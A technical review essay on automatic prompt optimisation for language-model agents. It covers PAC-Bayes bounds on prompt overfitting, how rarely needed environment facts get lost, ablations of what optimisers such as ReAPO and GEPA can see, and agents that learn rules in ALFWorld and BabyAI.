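Learning theory bounds how much worse a prompt can do on new tasks than on the sample a search used to choose it.

Let $R(p)$ be the true error rate of prompt $p$ over all the tasks that might come up, and $\hat{R}(p)$ its error rate on $n$ sample tasks. For a single prompt that someone picked before seeing the sample, the chance that $R(p)$ exceeds $\hat{R}(p)$ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. A search compares many prompts, so the limit has to hold for all of them at once. To get this, one fixes an acceptable total chance of failure, $\delta$, and gives each prompt a share of it, $\delta\pi(p)$. The $\pi(p)$ are probabilities that add up to at most 1, and they must not depend on the sample. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to $\delta\pi(p)$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

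$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(p)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for every prompt. The term $\ln(1/\pi(p))$ is the prompt's information content in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. $\pi(p)$ can be the probability that a language model would write the prompt itself. Common phrases then have low information content, and each extra word adds to the total.

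With $n = 200$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3. A 30-nat prompt has a gap of $\sqrt{33/400}$, or about 0.29. If it fails on 10% of the sample, its true error rate is at most 39%, with 95% confidence. An 800-nat prompt has a gap of about 1.42, so the bound is uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing that gap to 0.29 would take about 4,900 tasks.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, try to get useful bounds from a few hundred examples, where earlier work had thousands. They do this mainly by telling the language model that supplies $\pi$ something about the task. In one experiment, they used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments were hate speech. With no context, the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" had a negative log-probability of 39.6 nats under $\pi$. This fell to 26.9 when the model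 first read a short announcement that a prompt for detecting hate speech would follow. Their theorem also lets researchers fit this context to $m$ of the $n$ examples, but the bound on the gap then depends on the remaining $n-m$.

They then ran ProTeGi to minimise the bound instead of the error rate on the sample. These bounds hold with 90% confidence.

| ProTeGi's goal | Context for $\pi$ | Prompt | Cost in nats | Sample error | Bound | Test error |
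|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bound | Short announcement | "Is this hate speech?" | 17.4 | 13.1% | 46.8% | 11.2% |
| Lowest bound | Fitted to earlier prompts | "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | 28.9 | 13.3% | 69.5% | 10.4% |
| Lowest sample error | Short announcement | A 30-word question about hatred of particular groups | 83.3 | 8.7% | 163% | 14.1% |

The 30-word prompt had the lowest error on the sample and the highest on the test, which looks like overfitting but could be chance, because the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap. The program also tested the three prompts on different numbers of examples. With equal numbers, the long prompt's bound would be about 95%. The best bound, 46.8%, is barely better than the 50% error expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

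The 30-word prompt came to about 2.8 nats per word. At that rate, 800 nats corresponds to about 290 words, fewer than PromptAgent's medical exam prompt contains. The bound is therefore useless for the long prompts that PromptAgent and GEPA produce, at least with samples of the usual size.

The experiment shows that a search with a penalty for improbable text can end with short, general prompts. Most optimisers have no such penalty and keep the prompt with the best score, which can be a long prompt with a useless bound. The bound limits what anyone can guarantee about a prompt, but it doesn't predict what a search will produce. In *TextReg*'s experiments, for instance, TextGrad's prompts grew more than eightfold.

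Prompt length also stops mattering if researchers score the finished prompts on fresh tasks. With $k$ finished prompts, each gets an equal share of the permitted failures, so $\pi(p) = 1/k$. For 20 prompts and 200 fresh tasks, the gap is 0.12 whether a prompt has ten words or a thousand. Zhou and Cheng's variant of GEPA comes close to this, because it writes all its prompts before validating 20 of them. Standard GEPA uses validation scores to decide which prompt to revise next, so some information about the validation tasks leaks into later prompts and weakens the guarantee.

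Where a search does include a penalty of this kind, it is largest for surprising text. "Check your work before you answer" gets a small penalty because language models are trained on many sentences like it. The warning that book_room returns "ok" when a booking fails gets a large penalty for its length, since neither the tool's name nor its fault is easy to predict. Such a penalty would therefore favour prompts that leave out environment knowledge, unless the model that sets the penalty has been given the tool's documentation.

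### Facts that few tasks need

Suppose a fact about the calendar system, such as one building refusing bookings longer than four hours, matters in 1 request out of 50. The figures below for this case come from elementary probability, not from any paper.

If 2% of tasks need a particular fact, a round of GEPA, whose optimiser reads three tasks at a time, has a $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 6%, chance of including one of them. With PromptAgent's batches of five, the chance is about 10%. Over 50 rounds of three tasks, the chance of including at least one is 95%.

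Keeping the fact in the prompt is harder, because it can raise accuracy by at most 2 points. If the prompt solves about 70% of tasks, its score on 100 validation tasks has a standard error of 4.6 points, more than twice the possible gain. Scoring both prompts on the same tasks removes some of this noise, but not enough to detect such a small gain reliably. Giummarra and colleagues estimated that, in a GEPA run with 100 tasks and nine candidates, chance alone could produce a gain of 3.8 points.

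A validation set may also contain no task that needs the fact.

| Validation tasks | Example | Expected tasks that need the fact | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | GEPA on AIME | 0.9 | 40% |
| 100 | Illustration | 2 | 13% |
| 150 | PromptAgent's default | 3 | 5% |
| 300 | GEPA on HotpotQA | 6 | 0.2% |

Two features of GEPA reduce the problem. First, its small test has three tasks, so if one failed for lack of the fact, a new prompt that includes it can gain 33 points on that test. Second, a prompt with the fact could then stay in the pool if it is the only one to solve a long booking in that building. But GEPA still chooses the final prompt by average score, to which the fact adds 2 points.

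The problem is worse in an environment with many such quirks. Twenty-five facts that each affect a different 2% of tasks could together raise the score by up to 50 points, yet a search that adds and tests them one at a time could reject every one.

*p1* provides evidence that averaging over many tasks hides differences between prompts. In its experiments, a small Qwen model learns to write prompts by reinforcement learning, and the reward is a frozen model's accuracy under each prompt. The researchers sample $N$ prompts and collect $M$ answers to one question under each. Let $p_n$ be the true chance of a correct answer under prompt $n$, $v$ the average of $p_n(1-p_n)$ over the prompts, and $d$ the variance of the chances $p_n$ themselves. The expected variance of the measured scores is then

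$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{v}{M} + d$$

The variance in the prompts' scores comes partly from luck in the answers and partly from real differences between the prompts, and a search can learn only from the real differences. In an invented example, two prompts solve a question 90% and 10% of the time, and each prompt is tested 16 times per question. The real difference contributes 0.16 to the variance between their scores, and luck about 0.003. If we add 29 questions that both prompts solve half the time, the real difference contributes about 0.0002 to the variance of the average score, and luck about 0.0003.

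Something similar happened on competition maths, where the reward never rose with all 30 AIME problems from 2024 as training tasks. The researchers then chose small groups of problems on which the sampled prompts differed most. Training on the best pair raised accuracy from 47.0% to 54.0% on the 2025 problems and from 54.4% to 62.2% on the 2026 problems. On IFBench, where the same prompt tends to help many tasks, using all the training tasks worked better. The model scored 39.5% after training on 64 tasks, 35.4% after training on one, and 35.0% without an optimised prompt.

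The gain on maths may be partly due to luck. The pair was the best of five selections the researchers tried, and another selection, a single problem, lowered the 2025 score to 45.0%. With a smaller target model, the best pair raised the 2025 score by only 1.4 points.

These results support the idea of dilution but don't test rare facts. The winning prompt gave very general advice, telling the model to think aloud without editing, including doubts and dead ends. GEPA's prompt, trained on the same 2024 problems, included a formula about line segments of fixed length between two axes. It scored 46.9% on the 2025 problems, no better than the model without an optimised prompt.

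The filtering in *p1* could even make rare facts harder to learn. If none of the sampled prompts contains the fact about long bookings, they all fail the tasks that need it. The filter would then probably drop those tasks, because the prompts' scores on them don't differ. The scores would differ only if the optimiser included the fact in a prompt, which would require it to have guessed the fact or received the refusal message as input.

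### What the optimiser can know

An optimiser can write only what it learned in training or what the program shows it, regardless of the meta-prompt or the size of the validation set. Training can supply domain knowledge, such as the hearsay rules, but environment knowledge is usually too local or too recent to be in the training data.

An optimiser can learn much less about its environment from scores than from traces. Suppose the calendar accepts bookings for the largest room only with a four-digit cost code. There are 10,000 possible codes, and each score can only show whether one guess is right. An optimiser that reads only scores would need about 5,000 guesses on average, each with its own rollouts, and it would first have to suspect that a code exists. If the booking tool's error message contains the code, an optimiser that reads traces could learn it from a single one.

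The experiments with GEPA fit this explanation. Its HotpotQA prompt gained environment knowledge from feedback that named the missing articles. On PUPA, the privacy task, the feedback contained only the two parts of the score, for answer quality and leaked personal details. The optimiser could still read the traces, but its prompts mostly restated general privacy rules. Both tasks used the same meta-prompt, which asks for niche facts. The tasks differ in other ways, and rewriting a private request may involve fewer local facts than searching Wikipedia. A cleaner test would change only what the optimiser sees.

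The explanation also accounts for the general prompts in *p1*, where the model that writes the prompts is never shown a maths problem. Its meta-prompt asks for an effective system prompt for competition maths and adds that the model should "think and reason like a human". Training with the reward can therefore only make some of the prompts it already generates more likely than others.

This limit applies only to a prompt's content, so an optimiser with no new facts can still write a long prompt, as GPT-4 did for PromptAgent's medical exam task. Access to facts doesn't guarantee a better prompt either, because the facts may apply only to the training tasks, as with GEPA's formula for line segments.

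### When a few words are enough

If a model already has the knowledge a task needs, the prompt only has to bring it out, which can take very few words. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) study this in a setting simple enough that they can find the best prompt by trying them all. Their predictors learn to continue sequences of coin flips, and a prompt is a sequence of flips that the predictor sees first.

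In one experiment, half the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The aim is to find a prompt that makes the predictor continue like the 70% coin. A natural prompt would be a typical sample from that coin, such as seven heads and three tails. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, so this prompt gives odds of about 339 to 1. Five heads in a row give odds of about 525 to 1 with half as many flips.

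The best prompt in this example is all heads and as long as the rules allow, so the theory doesn't favour short prompts as such. In another experiment, where the task was a 60% coin that never appeared in training, the best prompt sometimes stayed the same as the researchers raised the length limit, then jumped to a much longer one. Wenliang and colleagues suggest that short prompts may have been reported to work best partly because too few long ones were searched. There are 32 possible prompts of five flips but 32,768 of fifteen, and the number grows far faster when prompts are made of words.

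They also tested real language models, GPT-2 and Gemma-3, which they had trained further on film reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the candidate prompts, which ranged from single adjectives to descriptions of about 20 words. The researchers measured how well each prompt helped the models predict real positive or negative reviews. The best prompts averaged around three words. For Gemma-3, they included "Excellent." and "An easy 10 out of 10." for positive reviews, and "Regrettable." for negative ones.

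Even here, the search took about 1,700 reviews to find the best prompt half the time, while many prompt optimisation papers use around 200. For GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prompts for both positive and negative reviews.

The three-word average may not carry over to agents. The film prompts are openings for a text rather than instructions, and the models had no training in following instructions. The score measures how well a model predicts text, and no candidate was much longer than 20 words. Most importantly, the prompt only had to convey whether the reviewer liked the film, and the models had already learned to write both kinds of review. A longer description could also hurt by mentioning something, such as the animation, that doesn't fit most of the reviews.

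Wenliang and colleagues expect the best prompt length to depend on how specific the task is. If the task were to reproduce one particular review, the best prompt could be the whole review followed by an instruction to repeat it. The calendar assistant's task is closer to that case than to writing a positive review, because the assistant needs tool names and booking rules that it can't have learned in training.

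## Ablation experiments: what the optimiser is allowed to see

If an optimiser gets its local facts from traces, it should write more general prompts when researchers remove the traces. Such a test, which removes one part of a system to measure how much it matters, is called an ablation. Dumitrescu and colleagues ran one on ReAPO, their agent that studies results and edits prompts.

### Three levels of access

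With full access, the optimiser can open any training task and read the request, the expected answer, the target model's trace, the score and the grader's comments. With feedback only, it gets each task's score and the grader's comments on failures, but can't see the requests or the traces. With the total score only, it gets a single number after each round. At every level it can still read the current prompts, the tool descriptions and the required answer format.

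The optimiser was either GPT-5 or the much weaker GPT-4.1 Mini, and the target was always GPT-4.1 Mini. The optimiser's standing instructions in ReAPO are to look up results. When the researchers removed the tools for doing so, GPT-4.1 Mini as optimiser kept trying to call them indefinitely, so the researchers also removed mentions of those tools from the instructions for the restricted runs.

The table gives test scores in per cent on four of the public benchmarks.

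| Optimiser | Access | HotpotQA | HoVer | IFBench | LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Seed prompt | 39.3 | 43.9 | 48.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5 | Full | 68.2 | 59.1 | 52.0 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | Feedback only | 66.6 | 55.7 | 53.3 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5 | Total score only | 66.8 | 58.5 | 51.0 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Full | 68.5 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Feedback only | 36.1 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 59.1 |
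| GPT-4.1 Mini | Total score only | 39.3 | 51.9 | 50.6 | 59.0 |

GPT-5 did almost as well without the traces. Its largest loss was 3.4 points, on HoVer with feedback only. On HotpotQA it gained 27.5 points over the seed prompt from total scores alone, compared with 28.9 with full access.

On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 29 points lower with only the total score than with full access. The 39.3 is the seed prompt's score, because ReAPO ended that search with the seed unchanged. Dumitrescu and colleagues conclude that an optimiser without strong knowledge of the task needs the traces and other detailed results. One benchmark is weak evidence for that conclusion. On HoVer, a similar search system with four prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 8.0 points from total scores and 10.4 with full access. Both restricted searches failed on HotpotQA, so the failures probably weren't only bad luck, but each score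 in the table comes from a single prompt run five times.

Feedback helped little when the optimiser couldn't see the tasks. On HoVer, GPT-5 did worse with such feedback than with the total score. A comment on a failed answer is hard to use without the question.

### The company tasks

The researchers then repeated the test on five agents from their employer, UiPath. One turns questions into SQL database queries, and another answers questions from a product catalogue. A third is the calendar assistant, which the paper calls Meeting Management. Claim History looks up denied insurance claims and suggests how to appeal. Customer Support passes each request to one of five specialist agents.

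Here they compared only full access and the total score, with GPT-5 as the optimiser and GPT-4.1 Mini as the target.

| Task | Seed prompt | Total score only | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 70.7 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| Meeting Management | 51.4 | 36.1 | 71.1 |
| Claim History | 66.6 | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Customer Support | 79.8 | 72.3 | 76.3 |

On the product questions, as on SQL, losing the detailed results cost less than one point. On Meeting Management it cost 35.0.

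That figure combines a 19.7-point gain from full access with a 15.3-point loss from optimising on total scores, both relative to leaving the prompt alone. ReAPO picks the prompt that did best on the training tasks from a set of candidates that includes the seed prompt. If the search followed its own rule, the harmful prompt must therefore have matched or beaten the seed in training and then done worse on new requests.

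The same thing happened on Customer Support with both levels of access. The optimised prompts beat the seed on the training tasks but fell below it on the test set. This agent must call exactly one specialist and pass on the reply word for word, and revisions that changed the routing tended to break that sequence. When GPT-5 was the target, ReAPO and GEPA both returned the original seed, a single sentence that tells the agent to pick the most appropriate specialist.

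The prompt that ReAPO wrote for the calendar assistant, in a separate run with GPT-5 as the target, shows what an optimiser can learn with full access. It includes the scheduling tool's working hours, a ban on weekend meetings, a default length of 30 minutes, and noon as the start time when the request gives only a date. If a slot is taken, it requires the assistant's report to begin "Meeting collision for between", followed by the two times. That phrase seems to be missing a word, and a model is very unlikely to invent it. GEPA's prompt for the same task also contains it, so both optimisers evidently copied it from the expected answers or the logs.

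These are clear cases of environment knowledge in an optimised prompt, but some of them are knowledge of the reference reports used for grading. Part of the score depends on a language model judging whether the report agrees with the reference report. ReAPO's prompt has a rule for what to mention after a successful booking: the default subject if the assistant used one, otherwise multiple participants if there are several, otherwise the duration. As with the style rules that GEPA wrote for gpt-6, the value of this rule depends on whether anyone besides the grader reads the reports.

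### Did GPT-5 already know the benchmarks?

To explain this pattern, Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that public benchmarks and common kinds of task appear in GPT-5's training data, so it can write what it learned in training into the prompt and needs only a score to check the result. On a specialised company task it has less to draw on, so the traces become valuable.

Some of the evidence fits this even better than they say. With full access, GPT-5 wrote a HotpotQA prompt in which one module's instructions begin "You are the final answerer for HotpotQA". The program it was tuning is called HotpotQAProgram, so GPT-5 could tell which benchmark it was working on. The SQL task is hardly a company setting. Its table names and one of its customers match Chinook, a public sample database about a music shop. In a tutorial by Cohere, which sells language models, an agent queries Chinook through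 four tools with the same names as UiPath's. The documentation of LangChain, a popular library for building agents, explains how to use those tools. GPT-5 has very likely seen this database, and probably agents built on it, many times.

The order of the losses fits the familiarity explanation less well. The researchers rank SQL and the product questions as widely common, Meeting Management as more specialised, and Claim History and Customer Support as proprietary. If familiarity were the main cause, the two proprietary tasks should have lost the most, but Claim History lost 7.6 points and Customer Support 4.0, far less than Meeting Management. Nobody measured how familiar GPT-5 was with any of the tasks.

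Claim History fits the explanation especially poorly, because it is a proprietary workflow and GPT-5 still gained 23.6 points on it from total scores alone. A likely reason is that the seed prompt often produced answers in the wrong format, with nested objects where the software required plain text. The optimiser could read the required format at every level of access, so it could fix this without seeing any failures. Whether the documentation contains the missing facts may matter more than whether the task is famous. The documentation evidently did not include the wording of the calendar reports.

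Even on public benchmarks, a strong optimiser can do worse with less feedback. In a side experiment on PUPA, the privacy task, Dumitrescu and colleagues merged the scores for answer quality and leaked details into one number, but let the optimiser read individual outputs. GPT-5's result dropped from 93.1 to 85.3, and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 91.4 to 84.2. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, reached 93.3 with the merged score. The researchers think it worked out from the outputs where the balance between privacy and quality was wrong, which depends more on skill in reading evidence than on stored facts. *optimize_anything* (2026), which tests a general-purpose text optimiser, found a similar effect on a facility-support dataset. With separate scores for each aspect of an answer, the search reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 rollouts. With only the total score, it took about 600, and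 the final test score was 82.5 instead of 86.3.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), from another research group, is the strongest counterexample. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite a model's harness, the code that controls what the model stores, looks up and sees, including its prompts. They tested this on three public classification datasets: predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of chemical reactions from the product. The optimiser could always read the code and scores of earlier versions, and the researchers varied only what else it saw.

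| What the optimiser saw | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Here a frontier model on public data lost about 15 points without traces, and summaries did not recover any of the loss. The result isn't directly comparable with ReAPO's, because a harness is a program and an optimiser may need logs to debug it. The datasets also contain many details a model can't easily guess, such as which of 215 charges the labels assign to a particular set of facts. Still, the result shows that a frontier model can't always do without traces on a public benchmark.

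### Advice to the optimiser

Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested a trimmed version of the skill prompt, the long set of written instructions that ReAPO's optimiser follows. The trimmed version keeps full access to traces but has the optimiser read five of the worst results instead of 15. It also drops the advice on analysing failures and allowing for noise. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, the trimmed version did worse on four of five public benchmarks, by margins ranging from 2.8 points on LiveBench-Math to 7.4 on HoVer. There was no clear difference on the fifth, IFBench.

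On HotpotQA and HoVer, the optimiser that read traces under the trimmed instructions did worse than the one that saw only the total score, by almost seven points on HoVer. This is probably because the instructions for the total-score runs kept most of the advice, including a rule about systems with several modules. The rule's example is a system that summarises, writes a query, summarises again and answers, exactly as the HotpotQA system does. Under the same rule, the summary passed to the query writer should include connecting facts, names and relations.

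So some of what looks like GPT-5's memory of HotpotQA came from a hint the researchers had put in its input. The hint can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4.1 Mini had the same hint and made no progress. GPT-5 either had more knowledge of the benchmark or was better at turning a hint into four working prompts, and the experiment can't show which.

### When traces don't reveal the problem

Dumitrescu and colleagues also compared ReAPO with GEPA on the company tasks, giving both full evidence and roughly the same number of rollouts, with GPT-5 as both optimiser and target. Agents have to end each run by calling a particular tool, but in some runs they didn't, so the researchers scored every prompt a second time with a rule that forces a final answer once the agent reaches a step limit.

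| Task | Scoring | Seed prompt | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim History | Normal | 57.3 | 90.3 | 80.2 |
| Claim History | Forced answer | 62.9 | 89.6 | 94.4 |
| Meeting Management | Normal | 44.0 | 70.0 | 85.9 |
| Meeting Management | Forced answer | 51.0 | 72.1 | 92.3 |
| Product Questions | Normal | 83.7 | 73.3 | 92.6 |
| Product Questions | Forced answer | 84.4 | 85.2 | 91.8 |

On SQL, ReAPO beat GEPA by 4.1 points under normal scoring.

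GEPA's prompt for the product questions scored ten points below the seed prompt it started from. The drop disappears when the software forces an answer, so the agent was failing to finish, and the prompt's advice on product questions was no worse than the seed's. The prompt describes a JSON answer in detail but never mentions the tool that ends the run. ReAPO's prompt for the same task tells the agent to end the run as soon as it has filled in the answer.

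ReAPO made GEPA's mistake on Claim History. It kept an early instruction to return JSON because the rest of the prompt still raised the score by 22.9 points over the seed, and its single line of revisions included no improved version without the error. GEPA keeps a pool of alternatives, which gives some protection against this, and it won on Claim History under normal scoring.

ReAPO had access to the traces throughout, including some from runs that continued past their step limit. GPT-5 compared the failures with the expected answers but did not work out that the agent needed to call a tool to finish. The same optimiser, on the same company's software, got this right on the product questions, where the traces or the original prompt may have named the tool. Traces may not show the action the agent should have taken if no run ever took it.

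GEPA's calendar prompt has a different kind of error. It sets the default meeting length at 60 minutes, when the task's rule is 30, and tells the agent to use another length if "the expected output specifies a different duration". The optimiser had access to the expected output and wrote the prompt as if the agent did too. The agent does not, so that instruction would be useless on a real booking.

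UiPath employs all the authors, paid for the work and sells agent products, so the comparison with GEPA needs some caution. The team designed the tasks and ran GEPA on them, and someone who knew GEPA better might have got better results from it. They do report unfavourable results, including the comparison they lost outright and the task where nothing beat the seed. The ablation doesn't depend on how well they ran GEPA, though it does support the value of tools they built.

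### Benchmark gains as a guide to unfamiliar settings

GPT-5 raised the HotpotQA score by 27.5 points without seeing any questions, answers or traces. An optimiser that already knows the task can make the same gain as one that learns from its environment, so a large gain on a public benchmark is weak evidence that the method would discover how an unfamiliar booking system behaves.

It is harder to say how much the detailed results would help there. The evidence that they matter on company work comes mainly from Meeting Management, one of five tasks, and full access included the expected answers and the grader's comments as well as the traces. Dumitrescu and colleagues didn't run the feedback-only condition on the company tasks, and no condition offers traces without an answer key. A firm putting an agent into a new system would usually have only traces, with no record of what should have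 happened. *AT-AT* (2026), a study of an optimiser that rewrites an agent's tools, found past traces useful and suggests that they could teach a new domain without human labels.

The calendar tools were also simpler than real ones. The assistant read a fixed set of events, and the scheduling tool checked its inputs and returned a confirmation or an error without contacting any outside service. It had no quirk like reporting "ok" for a failed booking, which only traces could expose.

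A better test would keep the same task but change its facts. Researchers could move the calendar assistant's default length from 30 minutes to 50, shift the working hours, rename the tools, and run the optimiser on both versions at each level of access. If GPT-5, when given total scores, did well on the original and badly on the altered version, the difference would measure how much it had relied on conventions it already knew.

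## Experiments with agents in unfamiliar environments

In *AutoManual*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote that the prompts from PromptAgent, OPRO and APE "are typically brief and lack environmental knowledge". They explained that those methods try to improve a model's reasoning, while their own deals with unfamiliar environments. They did not measure any of the prompts or include the three methods in their experiments. PromptAgent's prompts grew longer, so it is wrong to call them brief. The claim that they lack environmental knowledge is nearly right, though PromptAgent's tasks had no environment to learn about.

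Knowledge of the environment matters most when an agent acts in an unfamiliar one. Researchers often study this in text games because a game can have rules that no model would predict, and a program can check every outcome.

### A manual written from experience

ALFWorld is a simulated household that exists only as text. The agent reads a task, such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. It then moves around, opens containers and picks things up by issuing commands, and the game answers each one with a line or two of text. In AutoManual, several agents learn this household together, all running on GPT-4-turbo:

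1. The Planner reads the current rules and writes short Python programs to carry out the task. It sees what each program did and can revise its plan up to three times. It also lists the rules it is relying on.
2. The Builder reads the whole run and adds or rewrites rules. It first decides whether the main mistake came from a gap in the rules or from a Planner that didn't follow them, and it receives different instructions in each case.
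3. If the number of rules goes above 12, the Consolidator merges those that overlap.
4. After up to 36 practice tasks, the Formulator groups the rules under headings and writes them up as a manual.

Like ACE, AutoManual builds its prompt from separate entries. It relies on the next practice task to reveal a bad rule, and never scores two versions of the rules against each other as a prompt optimiser would.

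The finished manual has ten rules, most with an example from a practice run. One begins "Objects can be found in unconventional locations" and gives the example of a bar of soap that the agent found on the toilet. The Builder added the rule that the agent "can only hold one object at a time" after an agent holding one statue tried to take a second and the game returned only "Nothing happens". According to a third rule, the microwave will heat a mug even if there is an egg inside and the agent is still holding the mug.

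A model might guess the carrying limit, but it would be unlikely to guess the microwave rule, which makes no sense in a real kitchen. The Builder almost certainly learned that rule from the game. Much of the rest of the manual is procedure, such as a program that searches containers one after another.

Chen and colleagues then tested the manual on 134 new tasks, using GPT-4-turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo as the agent. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

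| Method | Human examples | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12 | 41.9 | 76.8 |
| Reflexion | 12 | 59.8 | 85.9 |
| ExpeL | 12 | 52.2 | 79.2 |
| AdaPlanner | 6 | 63.3 | 76.4 |
| AutoManual's Planner with saved solutions, no rules | 1 | 66.5 | 88.1 |
| AutoManual | 1 | 86.2 | 97.4 |

ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting. Reflexion adds notes on its own failures and tries the same task again, and ExpeL extracts general rules from Reflexion's finished runs. AdaPlanner writes its plans as code and saves the ones that work. AutoManual needed only one human example, though the researchers also gave it a few starting rules that they derived from that example.

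The Planner with saved solutions is the best comparison, because it differs from AutoManual only in having no rules. It keeps a working program for each type of task, along with notes on failures. Adding the rules raised the success rate by 9.3 points for GPT-4-turbo and 19.7 for GPT-3.5-turbo. They helped most when the task was to put two objects somewhere. Without the rules, the Planner tended to copy a program that had worked when both objects were in the same place, even though it fails when they are apart. The rules raised GPT-4-turbo's success on these tasks from 39.2% to 90.2%.

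Chen and colleagues also tested when the Builder should write its rules. When it wrote them only after the practice runs had ended, the rules raised success just 2.6 points above the saved solutions alone, probably because the Planner never tried them out and so nothing corrected the bad ones. Removing the examples attached to the rules lowered success from 97.4% to 92.7% with GPT-4-turbo and from 86.2% to 76.8% with GPT-3.5-turbo, yet an optimiser trying to shorten this manual would probably cut the examples first.

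The test used the same six types of task and the same household rules as the practice runs, so it shows that the manual works in new rooms but not whether it would work in a different game. Chen and colleagues also report that their agents explore little, because they try only solutions they already have in mind, and that the Planner sometimes ignores the manual. Researchers have since measured both problems in other agents.

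### One missing rule in a grid game

Unlike AutoManual, *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) searches over prompts. Its agents play BabyAI, a set of small grid puzzles, in the version from BALROG, a benchmark of games for language models. The agent receives a mission, such as "put the green key next to the grey box", and a description of the few cells in front of it. It can turn left or right, go forward, pick up an object, drop it, or open a door.

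BALROG's standard agent does all of this with one prompt. Fernandes and colleagues split the work between a descriptor, which writes a short account of whatever in the scene matters for the mission, and an actor, which reads that account and chooses the next action. Each has its own prompt. Their optimiser, RAPOA, improves the two prompts in repeated cycles:

1. The agent plays 20 new episodes. An episode is one attempt at a mission, with at most 64 steps.
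2. An analyser reads six of these episodes. At each step it can compare the real scene with the descriptor's account, the actor's plan and the action taken. It decides which prompt caused the most important failure and suggests a change, sometimes with a few alternatives.
3. A mutator edits that prompt, changing as few words as possible.
4. The program keeps the new prompt only if it does better than the old one on practice episodes, and then again on a fixed set of 20 selection episodes.

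After 20 cycles, the researchers tested the final prompts on 120 new episodes. One model, gpt-oss-20b, did all the work.

The hardest of the five tasks is PutNext, in which the agent must pick up one object and put it beside another. The researchers started the search from either a plain prompt that contained little more than a list of actions, or a detailed prompt they had written themselves that explained how to win each type of mission. The table gives the results on PutNext.

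| Agent | Prompt | Success on PutNext |
|---|---|---|
| Standard BALROG agent | Plain or detailed | 0% |
| Descriptor and actor | Plain | 10.0% |
| Descriptor and actor | Detailed | 8.3% |
| Descriptor and actor | Optimised from the plain prompt | 6.7% to 13.3% |
| Descriptor and actor | Optimised from the detailed prompt | 8.3% to 77.5% |

The ranges cover runs with different rules for accepting a new prompt. Fernandes and colleagues report 72.5% as their best result on PutNext, although their table includes a run that scored 77.5%.

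The researchers attribute the whole rise from 0% to the optimiser because the standard agent failed in every test. But the rise followed three changes: the split into two agents, the detailed prompt and the search. The first two brought the agent only to 8.3%, so most of the rise came from the search, but the search succeeded only when it started from the detailed prompt. The researchers didn't optimise the standard agent from that prompt, so they can't tell whether the split was necessary.

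In the run that reached 72.5%, the important change was a few sentences added to the actor's prompt. They end with the advice to "only drop when the target is two cells away and facing towards it". A dropped object lands in the cell directly in front of the agent, so to put a key next to a box, the agent has to stop with one empty cell between them and drop the key there.

The detailed prompt contained bad advice on this point. Its instructions were to drop the object when "adjacent" to the target and, in every type of mission, to face the target directly. An agent that follows both ends up with the box in the cell where the key has to land. The optimiser had therefore corrected a mistake in the researchers' prompt as well as adding a missing fact.

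### Where the rule came from

Fernandes and colleagues wrote a description of the game's physics by hand and gave it to the analyser and the mutator. It covers the actions, the limited field of view, walls, doors and keys, and the rule that the agent can carry only one object. They did not give it to the descriptor or the actor, so those two could use this information only if the optimiser put it into their prompts.

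An optimised prompt from this experiment can therefore contain facts that no agent discovered by playing. In one door-opening run that began from the plain prompt, the optimiser added rules about using a key that matches the door. The physics text already explains matching keys, so the optimiser may just have repeated information the researchers gave it. AutoManual's Builder, in contrast, worked out the carrying limit from a failed attempt to take a second statue.

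The rule about dropping objects has a different origin. The physics text describes the action only as dropping "the object currently being carried", without mentioning where it lands. Fernandes and colleagues report that the analyser worked out the landing place from failed episodes. A separate run produced the same rule in different words. Memory of the game from training was evidently not enough on its own, because the same model had the same text when it started from the plain prompt and never got past 13.3%. The model might still have remembered the game, since BabyAI dates from 2018 and the physics text includes its name.

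The optimiser could learn the rule only from a task that involved putting objects next to each other. None of the prompts optimised on the other four tasks raised success on PutNext above 15%. An agent that only opens doors doesn't observe where a dropped key lands. Similarly, an optimiser working on the calendar assistant would learn that book_room returns "ok" for a failed booking only if some of the training requests involved a room that was already taken.

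The rule was also easy to miss, even on the right task. Fernandes and colleagues compared a strict and a loose version of the first test for a new prompt. The strict version required a better average across all 20 practice episodes, while the loose one required it only on the episodes that had prompted the change. They ran each version four times from the detailed prompt, with different margins for improvement. The strict runs averaged 27.5% on PutNext and the loose ones 69.4%. The agent hardly ever succeeded at the start, so even a useful revision could score close to zero and fail the strict test.

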